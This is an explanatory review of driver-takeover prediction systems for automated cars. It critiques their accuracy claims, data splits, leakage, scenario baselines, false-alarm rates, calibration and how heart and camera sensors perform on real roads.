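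The researchers began with a pilot study of 19 drivers. When the simulated car gave no warning, every driver remained absorbed in the task and crashed, leaving no takeovers to measure. The researchers dropped that condition, so MUST cannot predict how a driver will respond when a car fails without issuing a takeover request.

The main study had 29 drivers, with an average age of 25. Each went through 13 scenarios at 50 km/h while using a phone, drinking or watching a video. The hazards included a car door opening, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus stop and a road closed for construction. A beep and a text message came 5 seconds before the driver would reach the hazard. If every driver completed every scenario, there were 377 takeovers.

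All 13 takeover requests came within about 15 minutes, or roughly one every 70 seconds. A request can affect heart rate for almost a minute, so heart rate before one request may still be affected by the previous one.

Training has two stages. In the first, separate encoders learn to turn each kind of data into a short list of numbers. The encoders for the pulse, wrist movement and car data use temporal convolution, while those for the survey and scenario use simpler layers. The pulse encoder learns to estimate the driver's emotions, and the movement encoder learns to recognise the task.

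In the second stage, a fusion block combines the two sides using attention in both directions. The emotion side searches through earlier behaviour, with a delay, because Sheem and colleagues assume that feelings lag behind actions. The behaviour side uses emotion as general background. Another step, called feature-wise linear modulation, lets one side rescale the other:

new feature = a × old feature + b

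Here the network calculates a and b from the other signal. Setting a to 2 doubles the feature, and setting it to 0 removes it. The researchers first trained only the new parts, to avoid disrupting the encoders, and then fine-tuned the whole network.

They call the attention "causal" because it restricts which moments the network can use and because they assume that behaviour shapes emotion. Better predictions with this design don't prove that assumption, since a pattern can improve predictions without being a cause.

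MUST classified takeover time, measured to the switch to manual control, into three classes with 91% accuracy. It recognised the non-driving task with 95% accuracy. It was much less accurate for emotion, at 68% for valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and 51% for arousal (how activated the person is), each in three classes. Each prediction took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, which is fast enough for a car, although a car's computer would be slower.

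MUST also predicts anticipated collision time throughout the manoeuvre, because the minimum value alone doesn't show how a driver responded. In Sheem and colleagues' study, two drivers faced the same hazard and had nearly the same minimum, but one stopped and reversed while the other changed lanes smoothly.

The predicted collision time was off by 2.3 seconds on average. That is large compared with the average minimum collision times, which ranged from 0.73 to 2.53 seconds across the scenarios, but the error also covers moments when the hazard was far away and the collision time was long. Predictions of the minimum alone were off by 0.24 seconds on average, though this would understate the error if the researchers averaged the errors with their signs, because overestimates and underestimates would cancel out. The predictions went wrong for drivers who braked repeatedly or switched back and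 forth between manual and automated driving, who are the drivers a car would most need to identify.

### What the heart and the wrist contribute

An ablation removes part of a system and measures what it loses. Sheem and colleagues ran two sets. One compared ways of combining the signals:

| Method of combining | Takeover time | Task | Valence | Arousal | Collision-time error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
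| Before fusion training | 67% | 93% | 63% | 53% | 2.7 s |
| Features joined in one list | 81% | 89% | 65% | 54% | 2.5 s |
| Ordinary cross-attention | 83% | 93% | 58% | 49% | 2.5 s |
| Causal attention, both directions | 88% | 94% | 63% | 51% | 2.4 s |
| Rescaling only | 75% | 91% | 61% | 54% | 2.6 s |
| Full MUST | 91% | 95% | 68% | 54% | 2.3 s |

(The arousal score for the full system is 54% here and 51% in the team's summary of results.)

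Accuracy for takeover time rose by 24 points. Joining the features in one list accounted for 14 of those, and the more elaborate fusion added the other 10. Emotion and task recognition barely changed, so the improvement in takeover predictions did not come from much better estimates of the driver's state.

The other set of ablations varied the inputs. Using only the wrist IMU, the network recognised the task with 82% accuracy, and adding the car's data raised this to 91%. This gain is surprising because the car was driving itself, so its motion shouldn't depend on whether the driver was drinking. It probably arose because each scenario was paired with the same task, so the network could infer the task from the car's motion along the road.

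The network reached 62% accuracy for valence and 52% for arousal using only the pulse. Adding the survey cut arousal accuracy to 27%, and also adding scenario information brought it back to 53%. A network can learn to ignore a useless input, so a drop that large suggests a training problem. Sheem and colleagues report that emotion accuracy fell below 40% without the pulse.

The pulse is used to recognize emotions and the IMU to recognize tasks. The paper doesn't test how well takeover time can be predicted with either signal removed, so the 91% doesn't show whether heart data improve the predictions.

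There is some reason to expect a small loss, because MUST is worst at estimating arousal, the part of emotion that heart rate should reflect best. If the ratings followed a bell curve around the reported averages, always answering "neutral" would have been right about half the time, almost as often as the network. But the fusion block receives more than this final label, so the pulse could still contribute in some other way.

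The labels also limit the emotion scores, because drivers rated their feelings afterwards while watching a recording. In a check with five participants, these ratings fell into the same class as ratings given on the spot in 84% of cases.

### When excitement helps and when it hurts

Even a perfect estimate of arousal would be hard to use. Sheem and colleagues found that the correlations between emotion and takeover performance for individual drivers ranged from about −0.8 to +0.8. Some drivers responded faster and more safely when they were more aroused, while others did worse, so a network that applied one rule to everybody would be wrong for many of them.

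The range of correlations probably exaggerates the differences between drivers. With only 13 takeovers per driver, chance alone would give about two of the 29 drivers a correlation beyond ±0.5, but it would not usually produce one as strong as ±0.8.

Gu and colleagues found a similarly weak average effect. Across 300 takeovers, higher arousal was associated with a shorter minimum time to collision, but the correlation was only −0.14, so arousal explained about 2% of the variation. The average could be this small because the effect is small for every driver, or because it runs in opposite directions in different drivers.

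### Takeover times that do not fit their classes

Sheem and colleagues defined "fast" takeovers as the quickest quarter, up to 0.93 seconds, and "slow" ones as the slowest quarter, above 1.93 seconds. They called the rest "normal". These cut-offs are hard to reconcile with the average times they report for the 13 scenarios, which range from 1.41 to 3.02 seconds and fall in the "slow" range in six scenarios.

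The fast class is the bigger problem. In the scenario with the opening car door, takeover time was 2.26 ± 0.25 seconds. If 0.25 is a standard deviation, a time of 0.93 seconds is more than five standard deviations below the average. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how many values can be that far out, whatever the shape of the distribution. Applied to all 13 scenarios, it implies that at most about 10% of the takeovers could be fast, but the class should contain 25%.

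The printed spreads could be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and would be about five times smaller than the standard deviations. In that case, more of the takeovers could have been fast. But the spreads in the neighbouring columns can't be standard errors, because the drivers' arousal ratings would then vary by more than a nine-point scale allows. The same figures also include an average valence of 8.02 ± 4.48 for one scenario on that scale. This is impossible whether 4.48 is a standard error or a standard deviation, so at least one number is wrong and others may be too.

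If the classes contain 25%, 50% and 25% of the takeovers, always answering "normal" would be correct 50% of the time, far below MUST's 91%. If the scenario averages and standard deviations are right, a rule that used only the scenario's average and ignored the driver would be correct about 83% of the time, assuming takeover times roughly follow a bell curve. MUST would then be only about 8 percentage points better. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93% when the researchers tried other cut-offs, including 1.0 and 2.0 seconds, but a network that recognised the scenario would also stay accurate across those cut-offs.

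They also don't report how they divided the data between training and testing, or whether any driver appeared in both. It is unclear where the input windows end. The first phase of each event is the 5 seconds before the hazard appears, and the request comes 5 seconds before the driver reaches the hazard. If these are the same 5 seconds, the window begins when the beep sounds and includes the driver's arm moving to the wheel, so the IMU would be timing the takeover instead of predicting it.

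Sheem and colleagues repeated the training from ten random starting points, and accuracy varied by only one or two percentage points, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky start. The repeats don't test how well the network would do on new drivers, because every run used data from the same people. If the test set held a fifth of the takeovers, about 75, sampling error alone would be around 6 points in either direction.

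### Reading the driver from a camera

EmoTake, the system by Gu and colleagues, uses a $28.70 webcam and the car's speed, pedal positions and steering angle, with no heart or wrist sensor. In a simulator, 26 people aged 20 to 43 watched clips chosen to make them happy, angry, bored or calm. The car, travelling at 60 km/h, issued a takeover request 100 metres before an obstacle, which left 6 seconds to respond. Each person took over 12 times, giving 312 takeovers.

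Software first converts the video into measurements of the eyes, head, upper body and facial muscles, such as how far the inner eyebrows have risen. These go into iTransformer, a variant of the transformer. An ordinary transformer combines all the measurements from one instant and compares instants. iTransformer compares the whole 10-second trace of one measurement, such as eyebrow movement, with the traces of the others. This suits the problem because eyebrow and elbow movements are different kinds of measurement, even when they happen at the same moment.

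Gu and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to test the network on drivers who were not in the training data. It was 92% accurate for readiness, 89% for reaction time and 82% for quality. Always guessing the most common class would have been 75%, about 68% and 48% accurate, so the network did clearly better on all three.

The meaning of "readiness" is less clear. Drivers rated their own readiness and said they were "not ready" for three-quarters of the takeovers, but observers gave 58% of the takeovers one of the top two quality ratings. Many drivers who felt unready evidently coped well, so a car that acted on this prediction would intervene more often than necessary.

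Unlike the MUST team, Gu and colleagues removed inputs and measured the effect on predictions of reaction time. Accuracy fell by 7 points without the facial data, by about 6 without body posture, and by only 3 without eye movement. The drivers were all watching a video on a mounted tablet, which probably made their eye movements less informative than usual. Ordinary classifiers, including a random forest, also worked well on simple summaries of the same signals, which makes the random forest's poor performance in the DeepTake study seem even stranger.

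### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Feng and colleagues followed EmoTake in 2025 with Multi-TBP, which learns the different takeover outcomes together as related tasks. Sheem and colleagues list it at 90.8% for takeover time and 84.6% for takeover quality. They identify it as camera-based but don't give its sample, classes or split.

| System | Inputs | Sample | Takeover-time classes | Split | Accuracy |
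|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTake | Pulse, skin conductance, eyes, car, survey, task | 17 drivers, 765 situations | Cut-offs at 2.6 and 6.1 s | Random in one account, by driver in another | 93% |
| MUST | Pulse, wrist movement, car, survey, scenario | 29 drivers, up to 377 takeovers | Cut-offs at 0.93 and 1.93 s | Not reported | 91% |
| EmoTake | Camera, car | 26 drivers, 312 takeovers | Cut-offs at 1.22 and 2.10 s | Unseen drivers | 89% |
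| Multi-TBP | Camera | – | – | – | 91% |

The scores in the last column are not a reliable ranking of the systems, partly because the systems define their classes differently. A driver who presses the button after 2.3 seconds belongs to the quickest class in DeepTake but the slowest in MUST and EmoTake. The share of takeovers in the largest class also differs. EmoTake has the lowest score of the four, but it also has the clearest test on new drivers, which is usually harder. Gu and colleagues left accuracies out of their review of earlier systems because they considered such comparisons meaningless.

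EmoTake and ViE-Take reported very different accuracies despite their similar designs. Several researchers worked on both studies, and both used a camera, video clips, a straight road with obstacles and the same kinds of target. EmoTake's best accuracy was 89% for reaction time and 82% for takeover quality, compared with 65% and 48% for ViE-Take. One known difference is that EmoTake converts the face into muscle movements before training, while the ViE-Take networks work on the images directly. This conversion may help when data are scarce, but it seems unlikely to explain the 34-point gap in accuracy for takeover quality on its own.

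A fair comparison of the systems would require training them on the same takeovers, with the same classes, and testing them on the same held-out drivers. Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From Drivers*, cite evidence that takeover models often fail on scenarios or drivers unlike those in their training data. They propose replacing the single trained model with a library of past takeovers. Before issuing a takeover request, the system would search for cases with a similar driver, task and traffic, choose the one that went best and reuse its time budget. If the new takeover took a second longer than the old one and went badly, the system would add a second to the budget it stored. An engineer could inspect the case behind each decision, which is much easier than interpreting a network's weights. Mostafavi and colleagues have not yet published results for the method, and their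 proposed inputs include neither heart nor wrist data.

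## Testing a predictor on new drivers without leaking the answer

Several networks predict takeovers with about 90% accuracy, but a car has to make predictions for any driver, including people who weren't in the training data. Before relying on that figure, an assessor would ask whether it holds for new drivers, whether the inputs revealed the answer, how much of the accuracy came from data about the road scene, and how many warnings would be false on an ordinary trip.

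### Keeping each driver on one side of the split

Suppose 20 drivers each take over ten times. Ten of them are slow nine times out of ten, and the other ten are fast nine times out of ten. If researchers assign takeovers to the training and test sets at random, nearly every driver appears in both. A model that has learned only to recognise the driver can then score about 90% by predicting that person's usual result. On new drivers, it does no better than chance, which is 50%.

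People are easy to recognise from their heart signals. In *Steering through Time*, Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues (2026) had volunteers wear a wristband for a week and calculated RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, from data recorded during sleep. Differences between people accounted for 82% of the variation in RMSSD. A few seconds of data from a moving driver identify a person less reliably, but a network can usually also use other personal traits, such as resting pulse and typical skin conductance.

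Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tested a network on the same drivers with and without their data in its training set. Four men wore a wristband on public highways in a Toyota Prius running openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system. The network used their pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement to sort their awareness into four levels. The researchers trained it on three drivers at a time and tested it on all four.

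| Driver tested | Always guessing the commonest level | Driver absent from training | Driver present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 58% | 82–84% |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 83–86% |
| 3 | 32% | 57% | 86–91% |
| 4 | 33% | 55% | 86–87% |

The network was more accurate than always guessing the same answer, even on drivers whose data was not used in training, but its accuracy on them was roughly 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on drivers whose data was. Models trained on a single driver did best, averaging 93% accuracy on that driver. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues conclude that body signals differ greatly between people and that a car should adapt to its driver.

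The way the researchers cut the recordings suggests another explanation. Each window lasted 30 seconds and began 3 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring windows shared 27 seconds of data. The researchers put a random 70% of the windows into the training set. A typical test window therefore had a 91% chance (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) of having at least one of its two immediate neighbours in the training set. The network could often match a test window to a near copy without learning anything lasting about the driver.

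A later study by the same group, *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* (Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It held out whole trips for testing. For a driver with 26 trips, accuracy was 60% after training on his other trips, 54% when other drivers' data was mixed in, and 50% with only other drivers' data. The two datasets aren't identical, but personal data now seem to add about 10 percentage points instead of 40.

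Even the 60% may overstate how much the wristband reveals about awareness. The labels came from what the experiment required at each moment, and those requirements always came in the same order. One of the four classes also included sitting in a parked car, which a wrist sensor can detect regardless of what the driver is thinking.

The choice of split matters as much outside driving. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through an example with 30 people in which accuracy falls from 97% to 71% when all of each person's data go into either the training set or the test set. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the same change cut the area under the ROC curve from 0.89 to 0.69 on real voice recordings used to diagnose Parkinson's disease. This area is the probability that the model scores a random recording from a patient above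 one from a healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5.

Recognising people may not explain the whole drop. According to *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Little and colleagues argue that a model may also do badly on new people because it has not learned enough about the condition itself. A permutation test can help separate the two explanations. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses between people, keeping all of one person's recordings under the same label. The new labels are medically meaningless, so a model that still scores well under a random split must be recognising people. A takeover predictor with either problem isn't ready for new drivers, but training it on more drivers is more likely to fix the second.

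If a car will learn from its owner, testing on later trips by the same driver is also reasonable. *Take it Personally* (2026), which detects emotions from wearable pulse data, includes both tests, holding out whole people in one and whole days in the other.

A model can do well on average across new drivers and still fail for some of them. In the 30-person example, accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% between individuals, so a test on five drivers could look excellent or terrible depending on who they were. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) cites a finding from clinical speech research that smaller studies tend to report higher accuracy, as one would expect if lucky results are more likely to be published.

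A predictor fails this check if its score drops close to the base rate when it is tested on new drivers. If a paper doesn't report whether any driver was in both the training and test sets, an assessor should treat its score as applying only to familiar drivers.

### Finding the answer among the inputs

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in testing that it would not have in use, for example when the same driver appears in both the training and test sets. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines. Leakage usually causes no error message, but its signs are unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and classes that the model almost never confuses.

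Information about the test drivers can leak into a predictor before training starts. If Alrefaie's 794 candidate inputs had been independent columns of random numbers, the strongest would typically have had a correlation of about 0.3 with the outcome of 99 takeovers by chance. If researchers choose that column using all the takeovers and only then set some aside for testing, it will appear to predict the test outcomes too. To avoid this, researchers have to choose inputs, set scales and generate artificial examples using only the training drivers' data.

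A data window can also leak the answer if it includes the start of the takeover. An assessor should check when each window ends relative to the driver's first movement, then end the windows earlier and see how the score changes.

### Detecting a takeover and anticipating one

*BATON* applies this test to real Level 2 driving. Devices mounted on volunteers' windshields recorded video of the road and the driver, radar data, and the car's position and internal signals. The full dataset contains 205 hours from 173 drivers, and the researchers evaluated their models on a fixed subset with 150 drivers and 1,793 takeovers. More than 90% of those takeovers began with the driver braking, accelerating or steering, and the system apparently initiated the rest.

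Each model gets a 5-second window of data and predicts whether the driver will take over within the next 3 seconds. The researchers trained the models on 104 drivers, tuned them on 26 and tested them on the remaining 20. The task has two versions. In detection, the model receives the driver's pedal and steering inputs, so it can detect a takeover that is already under way. In anticipation, it doesn't receive those inputs, and each window before a takeover must end at least one second before the first such input.

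The researchers score the models by average precision. The model ranks all the windows from most to least likely to precede a takeover. For each window that does precede one, the researchers calculate the share of windows from the top of the ranking through that window that precede a takeover, and then they average these shares. If two windows out of ten precede a takeover and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. In a large dataset, a random ranking scores about the base rate, which is the share of all windows that precede a takeover.

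| Data given to the model | Average precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.520 | 0.120 |
| Everything except the automation's control signals | 0.478 | 0.120 |
| No driver inputs either, with windows ending earlier | 0.056 | 0.035 |

The first row includes signals showing whether the automation is on, which the researchers use to define a takeover. Removing those signals lowered the score only slightly, but removing the driver's actions eliminated nearly all of it. Part of that drop occurred because the stricter rule counts fewer windows as preceding a takeover, which lowers the base rate. But the score also fell relative to the base rate, from four times to 1.6 times.

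More elaborate models barely helped with anticipation. The researchers tried windows of up to 60 seconds, video features, body posture and a transformer, and the best score was 0.070, twice the base rate. The same kinds of model did well at detection, so the failure probably comes more from missing information than from a poor choice of network.

Practical performance is worse than the averages suggest. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per hour, the best detector caught 28% of takeovers. Models that tried to anticipate takeovers caught at most 2%, or two of the 92 in that test. This is a small sample, but results were similarly weak for a second group of drivers with 160 takeovers, even though the models had been tuned partly on those drivers' data, which should have raised the scores.

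When the researchers scored each takeover once instead of scoring every window, average precision for detecting takeovers was 0.72 for steering alone but 0.05 when steering and speed control switched off together. The pooled score hides this poor result on the takeovers that matter most, where the driver has to manage both steering and speed at once.

*BATON* also shows how much a predictor can gain from training on a driver's earlier trips. For predicting when drivers would switch the automation on, average precision was 0.45 on later trips by drivers in the training data but 0.24 for new drivers. For takeover detection, it was 0.53 for known drivers and 0.48 for new ones. Nearly every new driver also drove a car that wasn't in the training data, so these gaps include differences between vehicles.

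Readiness may still be predictable despite these results. *BATON* tests predictions of whether a driver will take over, whereas a readiness predictor estimates how well the driver would manage if the car needed help. At Level 2, taking over is usually the driver's own decision, perhaps to overtake or leave the motorway. *BATON* includes no ratings of how well drivers took over, and no data from a heart sensor, skin sensor or dedicated eye tracker. It suggests that gaze or body signals might make it possible to anticipate takeovers, but does not test this.

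*BATON* shows that a model tested on the same recordings can look useful or nearly useless, depending on whether the driver has already started to act. Sheem and colleagues' smartwatch windows may include the reach for the wheel, and *Driver-Net*'s windows begin after the takeover request. Neither score can count as evidence of anticipation until someone repeats the test with windows that end before the driver's first movement. A predictor whose score collapses on those windows fails the test.

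### Separating the scene from the driver

A model can pass both checks and still have learned little about the driver, because some hazards are harder than others for everybody. In the simulator experiment by Azimi and colleagues at Villanova University, 38 drivers were each due to take over six times, once for each combination of hazard (pedestrian or crash) and task (none, conversation or 2-back).

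With no task, drivers needed about 15.1 seconds from their first control input to clear the pedestrian hazard, compared with 8.6 seconds for the crash. In the pedestrian scenario, conversation shortened that time by 0.4 seconds and the memory task lengthened it by 0.1, but neither difference was significant. Drivers also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 metres per second squared, compared with 2.1 for the crash. The tasks had some smaller effects, such as on how much speed varied in the crash scenario.

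These durations start when the driver first acts, so they are not takeover times. Hakiminejad and colleagues report takeover times from the same experiment. When the hazard was the same, takeover times did not differ significantly between any of the three task conditions.

However, the pedestrian always came before the crash, so practice may explain part of the difference between the two hazards. They also required different manoeuvres, and a longer manoeuvre isn't necessarily worse. The experiment is better evidence that the scenario can dominate the measurements than that pedestrians are harder to handle than crashes.

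Azimi and colleagues hypothesised that body signals would predict driving performance, but their study leaves the question open. They report only how heart, skin and brain measurements differed between conditions, with no model linking those measurements to the driving. RMSSD did not differ significantly between conditions in the main analysis.

That heart result is weak evidence in either direction. RMSSD averaged about 195 milliseconds in the pedestrian scenario with no task, compared with 67 milliseconds for the group's sleeping volunteers. Values that high during simulated driving suggest that the recordings missed some heartbeats. The stated filter rejected a recording if successive intervals differed by more than 2.5 seconds, but one missed beat changes an interval by only about 0.8 seconds, so the filter could have left many missed beats in the data.

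The skin conductance results are also hard to interpret. Drivers had fewer responses during the two tasks than with no task, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But the number of responses per minute did not differ significantly, so the totals may have been lower only because the task periods were shorter.

Researchers can measure the scene's contribution with a scenario-only baseline, a model that gets no information about the driver. The simplest version predicts the commonest outcome in each scenario:

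scenario-only accuracy = sum over all scenarios of (share of takeovers in that scenario × share of them with its commonest outcome)

If half of all takeovers involve a pedestrian and 80% of those are slow, while the other half involve a crash and 70% of those are fast, a baseline that predicts from the type of event alone scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 75%. Always answering "slow" would score 55%. A network with 80% accuracy therefore beats a constant guess by 25 points, but its information about the driver adds only 5 points over the baseline.

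A fuller baseline would use the same type of model as the predictor, with the hazard, traffic, speed and time budget as inputs. It should also include how many takeovers the driver has already done, because practice makes people faster. Researchers should fit it on the training drivers and test it on the same new drivers as the predictor.

Few studies compare a full model with one that uses only situation data. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe two earlier predictors, with accuracies of 79% and 70%, that combined information about the driver with traffic or environmental data, so those figures alone can't show how much the driver data contributed. Du and colleagues found that situation data alone scored nearly as well as their full model. Sheem and colleagues did not test this, but their published averages suggest that the scenario alone could account for most of their network's accuracy.

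Liang and colleagues describe physical readiness and visual attention as consistently validated inputs for predicting takeover time, by which they mean that the effects recur across experiments. An effect can recur in every experiment and still add little to a model that already has data on the hazard and the time budget.

A predictor fails this check if it can't beat the scenario-only baseline on new drivers. A harder test also holds out one type of hazard, for instance by training on crashes and testing on pedestrians. This matters because cars don't always have the scenario data. In San Antonio, the Ford hadn't detected a hazard, so its software could not have used the hazard type in a prediction.

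### Counting false warnings

A predictor that beats every baseline can still give mostly false warnings, because unready drivers may be rare. Sensitivity is the share of unready drivers the system warns, and specificity is the share of ready drivers it does not warn. Suppose both are 90% and the system assesses 1,000 drivers. If 100 are unready, it correctly warns 90 of them and falsely warns 90 of the other 900, so half of the warnings are false. If only 10 are unready, it correctly warns 9 and falsely warns 99 of the other 990, so about 92% of the warnings are false.

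Published figures can be much lower than 90%. *Highly automated driving* reports a model that predicted takeover success from drivers' attention and other mental abilities, measured outside the simulator. It identified 60.4% of failures and 79.4% of successes, for an overall accuracy of 70.8%. These percentages imply that about 45% of the takeovers failed, which would be far too many on a real road.

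| Share of takeovers that would fail | False warnings with 90% sensitivity and specificity | False warnings with the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 12% | 29% |
| 10% | 50% | 75% |
| 1% | 92% | 97% |

The model is the same in every row of the last column. Researchers need many failed takeovers to learn from, so their experiments often use difficult hazards and short time budgets. The resulting high failure rate makes precision, the share of warnings that are correct, look much better than it would in ordinary traffic.

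Continuous monitoring adds to the problem. A system that makes a prediction every half second makes 7,200 an hour. If the driver is ready the whole time and 1% of the predictions are wrong, the system raises 72 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one would require an error rate of about 0.014%.

The number of separate alarms could be smaller, because overlapping windows tend to share errors. *BATON*'s windows, for example, last 5 seconds and start half a second apart, so neighbours share 90% of their data. Researchers should therefore count false alarms per hour of driving, as *BATON* does, and report how many real cases the system catches at that false-alarm rate. An assessor should be suspicious of a paper that reports only accuracy, without showing how common each outcome was.

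### Setting a threshold for warnings

Most models produce a score between 0 and 1, and the car issues a warning when the score passes a set threshold. Choosing that threshold is easier if the score is calibrated, meaning it can be read as a probability. When a calibrated model gives a 20% chance of a bad takeover, one should follow about 20% of the time.

Calibration is different from accuracy. Halving every score would leave the ranking of drivers and the average precision unchanged, but the probabilities would be wrong. Researchers can check calibration by grouping similar predictions and counting the outcomes, but this takes a lot of data. If a perfectly calibrated model made 100 predictions of 10%, between 7 and 13 bad takeovers would typically follow, so a small test can't distinguish a true risk of 10% from one of 12%.

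Training on equal numbers of good and bad takeovers, as Du and colleagues did, usually makes the scores too high for real traffic. If only the base rate has changed, researchers can correct them using odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of good and bad takeovers, so that the training odds were 1, gives a driver an 80% chance of a bad takeover, or odds of 4. If 5% of real takeovers are bad, the real odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. The corrected odds are then 4 × 0.053 ÷ 1, or 0.21, which is a probability of about 17%. The correction does not help if drivers on the road also behave differently from those in the experiment.

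The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. If *p* is the probability of a bad takeover, and a warning would prevent the harm, then staying silent has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. The car should therefore warn when:

*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless warning, the system should warn drivers whose corrected risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. A driver with a corrected risk of 17% should get a warning, even though the takeover would probably go well. A driver with an uncorrected score of 40% has a corrected risk of only 3% and should not get a warning, but would get one if the system used the uncorrected score.

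A threshold of 0.5, a common default in software, weights false alarms and misses equally. That is hard to justify when a false alarm is an unnecessary chime and a miss could mean a collision at motorway speed. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the car does in response. Starting a takeover request a second early does little harm, but stopping the car in a live traffic lane could itself cause a crash. Frequent false alarms may also make drivers stop trusting the warnings.

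## Checking whether it works on real roads

A predictor can pass all these checks and still fail in traffic, because most tests put the new drivers in the same simulator as the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 takeover studies, 96% of which took place in simulators. On a road, takeovers start differently, the sensors shake, many drivers are older and less healthy than student volunteers, and a mistake can kill someone.

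### Most real takeovers begin with the driver

ADAS-TO, the dataset behind *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 people in 99 car models. About two-thirds of the clips come from cars running the manufacturer's own system, and the rest from cars running openpilot. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and the ten seconds after the automation switched off.

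In 60% of the clips, the takeover was routine: the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. The researchers, Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou, excluded these and the unclear cases. They analysed the remaining 6,206 clips, in which the car continued in its lane or kept following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which suggests that the driver's input often switched the automation off.

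This is a problem for a model trained on responses to takeover requests, because it learns how long people take to respond after a request. A Level 2 driver who brakes because a van has cut in receives no request, and has already done the hard part, noticing the van, before the car records a takeover. The model may still be able to estimate how long the driver's hands need to reach the wheel, but its training data contained no examples of people noticing a hazard unprompted.

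The real recordings in ADAS-TO include only clips in which somebody took over, so a driver who never reacts, like the one in San Antonio, would probably not appear in them.

The danger often continued after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision in the next five seconds was below the lowest in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five seconds.

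That sounds worse than it is. Time to collision keeps falling until the driver is slowing hard enough, relative to the vehicle ahead:

deceleration needed = closing speed² ÷ gap

With a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second, the driver has to slow 3.3 metres per second squared faster than the vehicle ahead before the time to collision starts to rise. Braking takes time to build up, so the time to collision can dip even when the driver responds promptly and competently. Wang and Zhou's data can't show whether the automation would have done better if it had stayed on. A model that treats every dip as a bad takeover would penalise drivers for situations that developed before they took control.

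ADAS-TO has no cabin video or body signals, but it provides a benchmark. Wang and Zhou trained a model to pick out the quarter-seconds in which the automation switched off while the car was closing on another vehicle. Its main inputs were the car's speed, the closing speed and the gap. On new drivers, it ranked a quarter-second with a takeover above one without 75.6% of the time. This rose to 76.5% when they added a measure of how much faster the car was closing than a typical human driver would have allowed. A model that anticipates takeovers from heart and hand signals would have to improve on these predictions from the road scene.

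### What a moving car does to the signals

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhysDrive*, tested whether a car could measure heart rate without touching the driver. Forty-eight people drove manually around Guangzhou, China, wearing ECG electrodes for reference. A radar unit detected the tiny chest movements that come with each heartbeat, while two cameras recorded the face, where the skin changes colour very slightly as blood pulses through it. The researchers trained networks on most of the drivers and tested them on others. The best results for each sensor were:

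| Sensor | Average error (beats a minute) | Correlation with true heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 3.7 | 0.97 |
| Colour camera | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| Near-infrared camera | 10.7 | 0.12 |

The camera network with an error of 6.3 beats a minute in these cars had an error of about 2 on a standard indoor dataset. Even the radar's error is large for predicting takeovers, because Du and colleagues counted a change of 2 beats a minute as a rise, and that is little more than half the radar's average error. A constant error would cancel out when the car measured a change in heart rate, but errors in a moving car vary with the road and the driver's movements.

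Lighting affected the cameras most. One network trained on indoor videos was off by 10.4 beats per minute at noon, 11.7 in cloud or rain, 12.5 at dawn or dusk, and 13.7 at night. Steady dim light caused fewer problems than bright light whose angle changed whenever the car turned. The network's estimates barely correlated with the true heart rate, so even the noon estimates were poor. Near-infrared cameras supply their own light and should work better in the dark, but blood changes reflected infrared less than visible light, so the pulse signal is weaker.

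Radar isn't affected by light, but it picks up vibration. Its heart-rate error was about 13%, or roughly half a beat a minute, higher on bumpy, congested roads than on smooth, clear ones. On smooth but congested roads, the increase was usually no more than 5%. All the sensors did worse when the driver was chatting, looking around and moving their shoulders, as many people do in an automated car.

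Radar is much further from measuring heart rate variability. When the researchers calculated heart rate from the heart's electrical waveform, as reconstructed by the radar networks, the average error was 29 to 35 beats a minute, depending on the network. The variability measure RMSSD depends on the exact timing of each beat, so this kind of radar can't yet provide it. Some of the error may come from the recordings, because the devices' clocks could differ by up to a second.

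De Castro and colleagues attached sensors to the bodies of seven drivers, six of them men, for a 34-kilometre rush-hour trip into central Brasília. They call the car Level 2, but they studied only its lane-keeping assistance and collision warning with automatic braking, so the drivers were probably controlling the speed themselves. The lane-keeping system works only above about 60 km/h, and average speeds ranged from 31 to 53 km/h, so it was presumably inactive for much of the journey.

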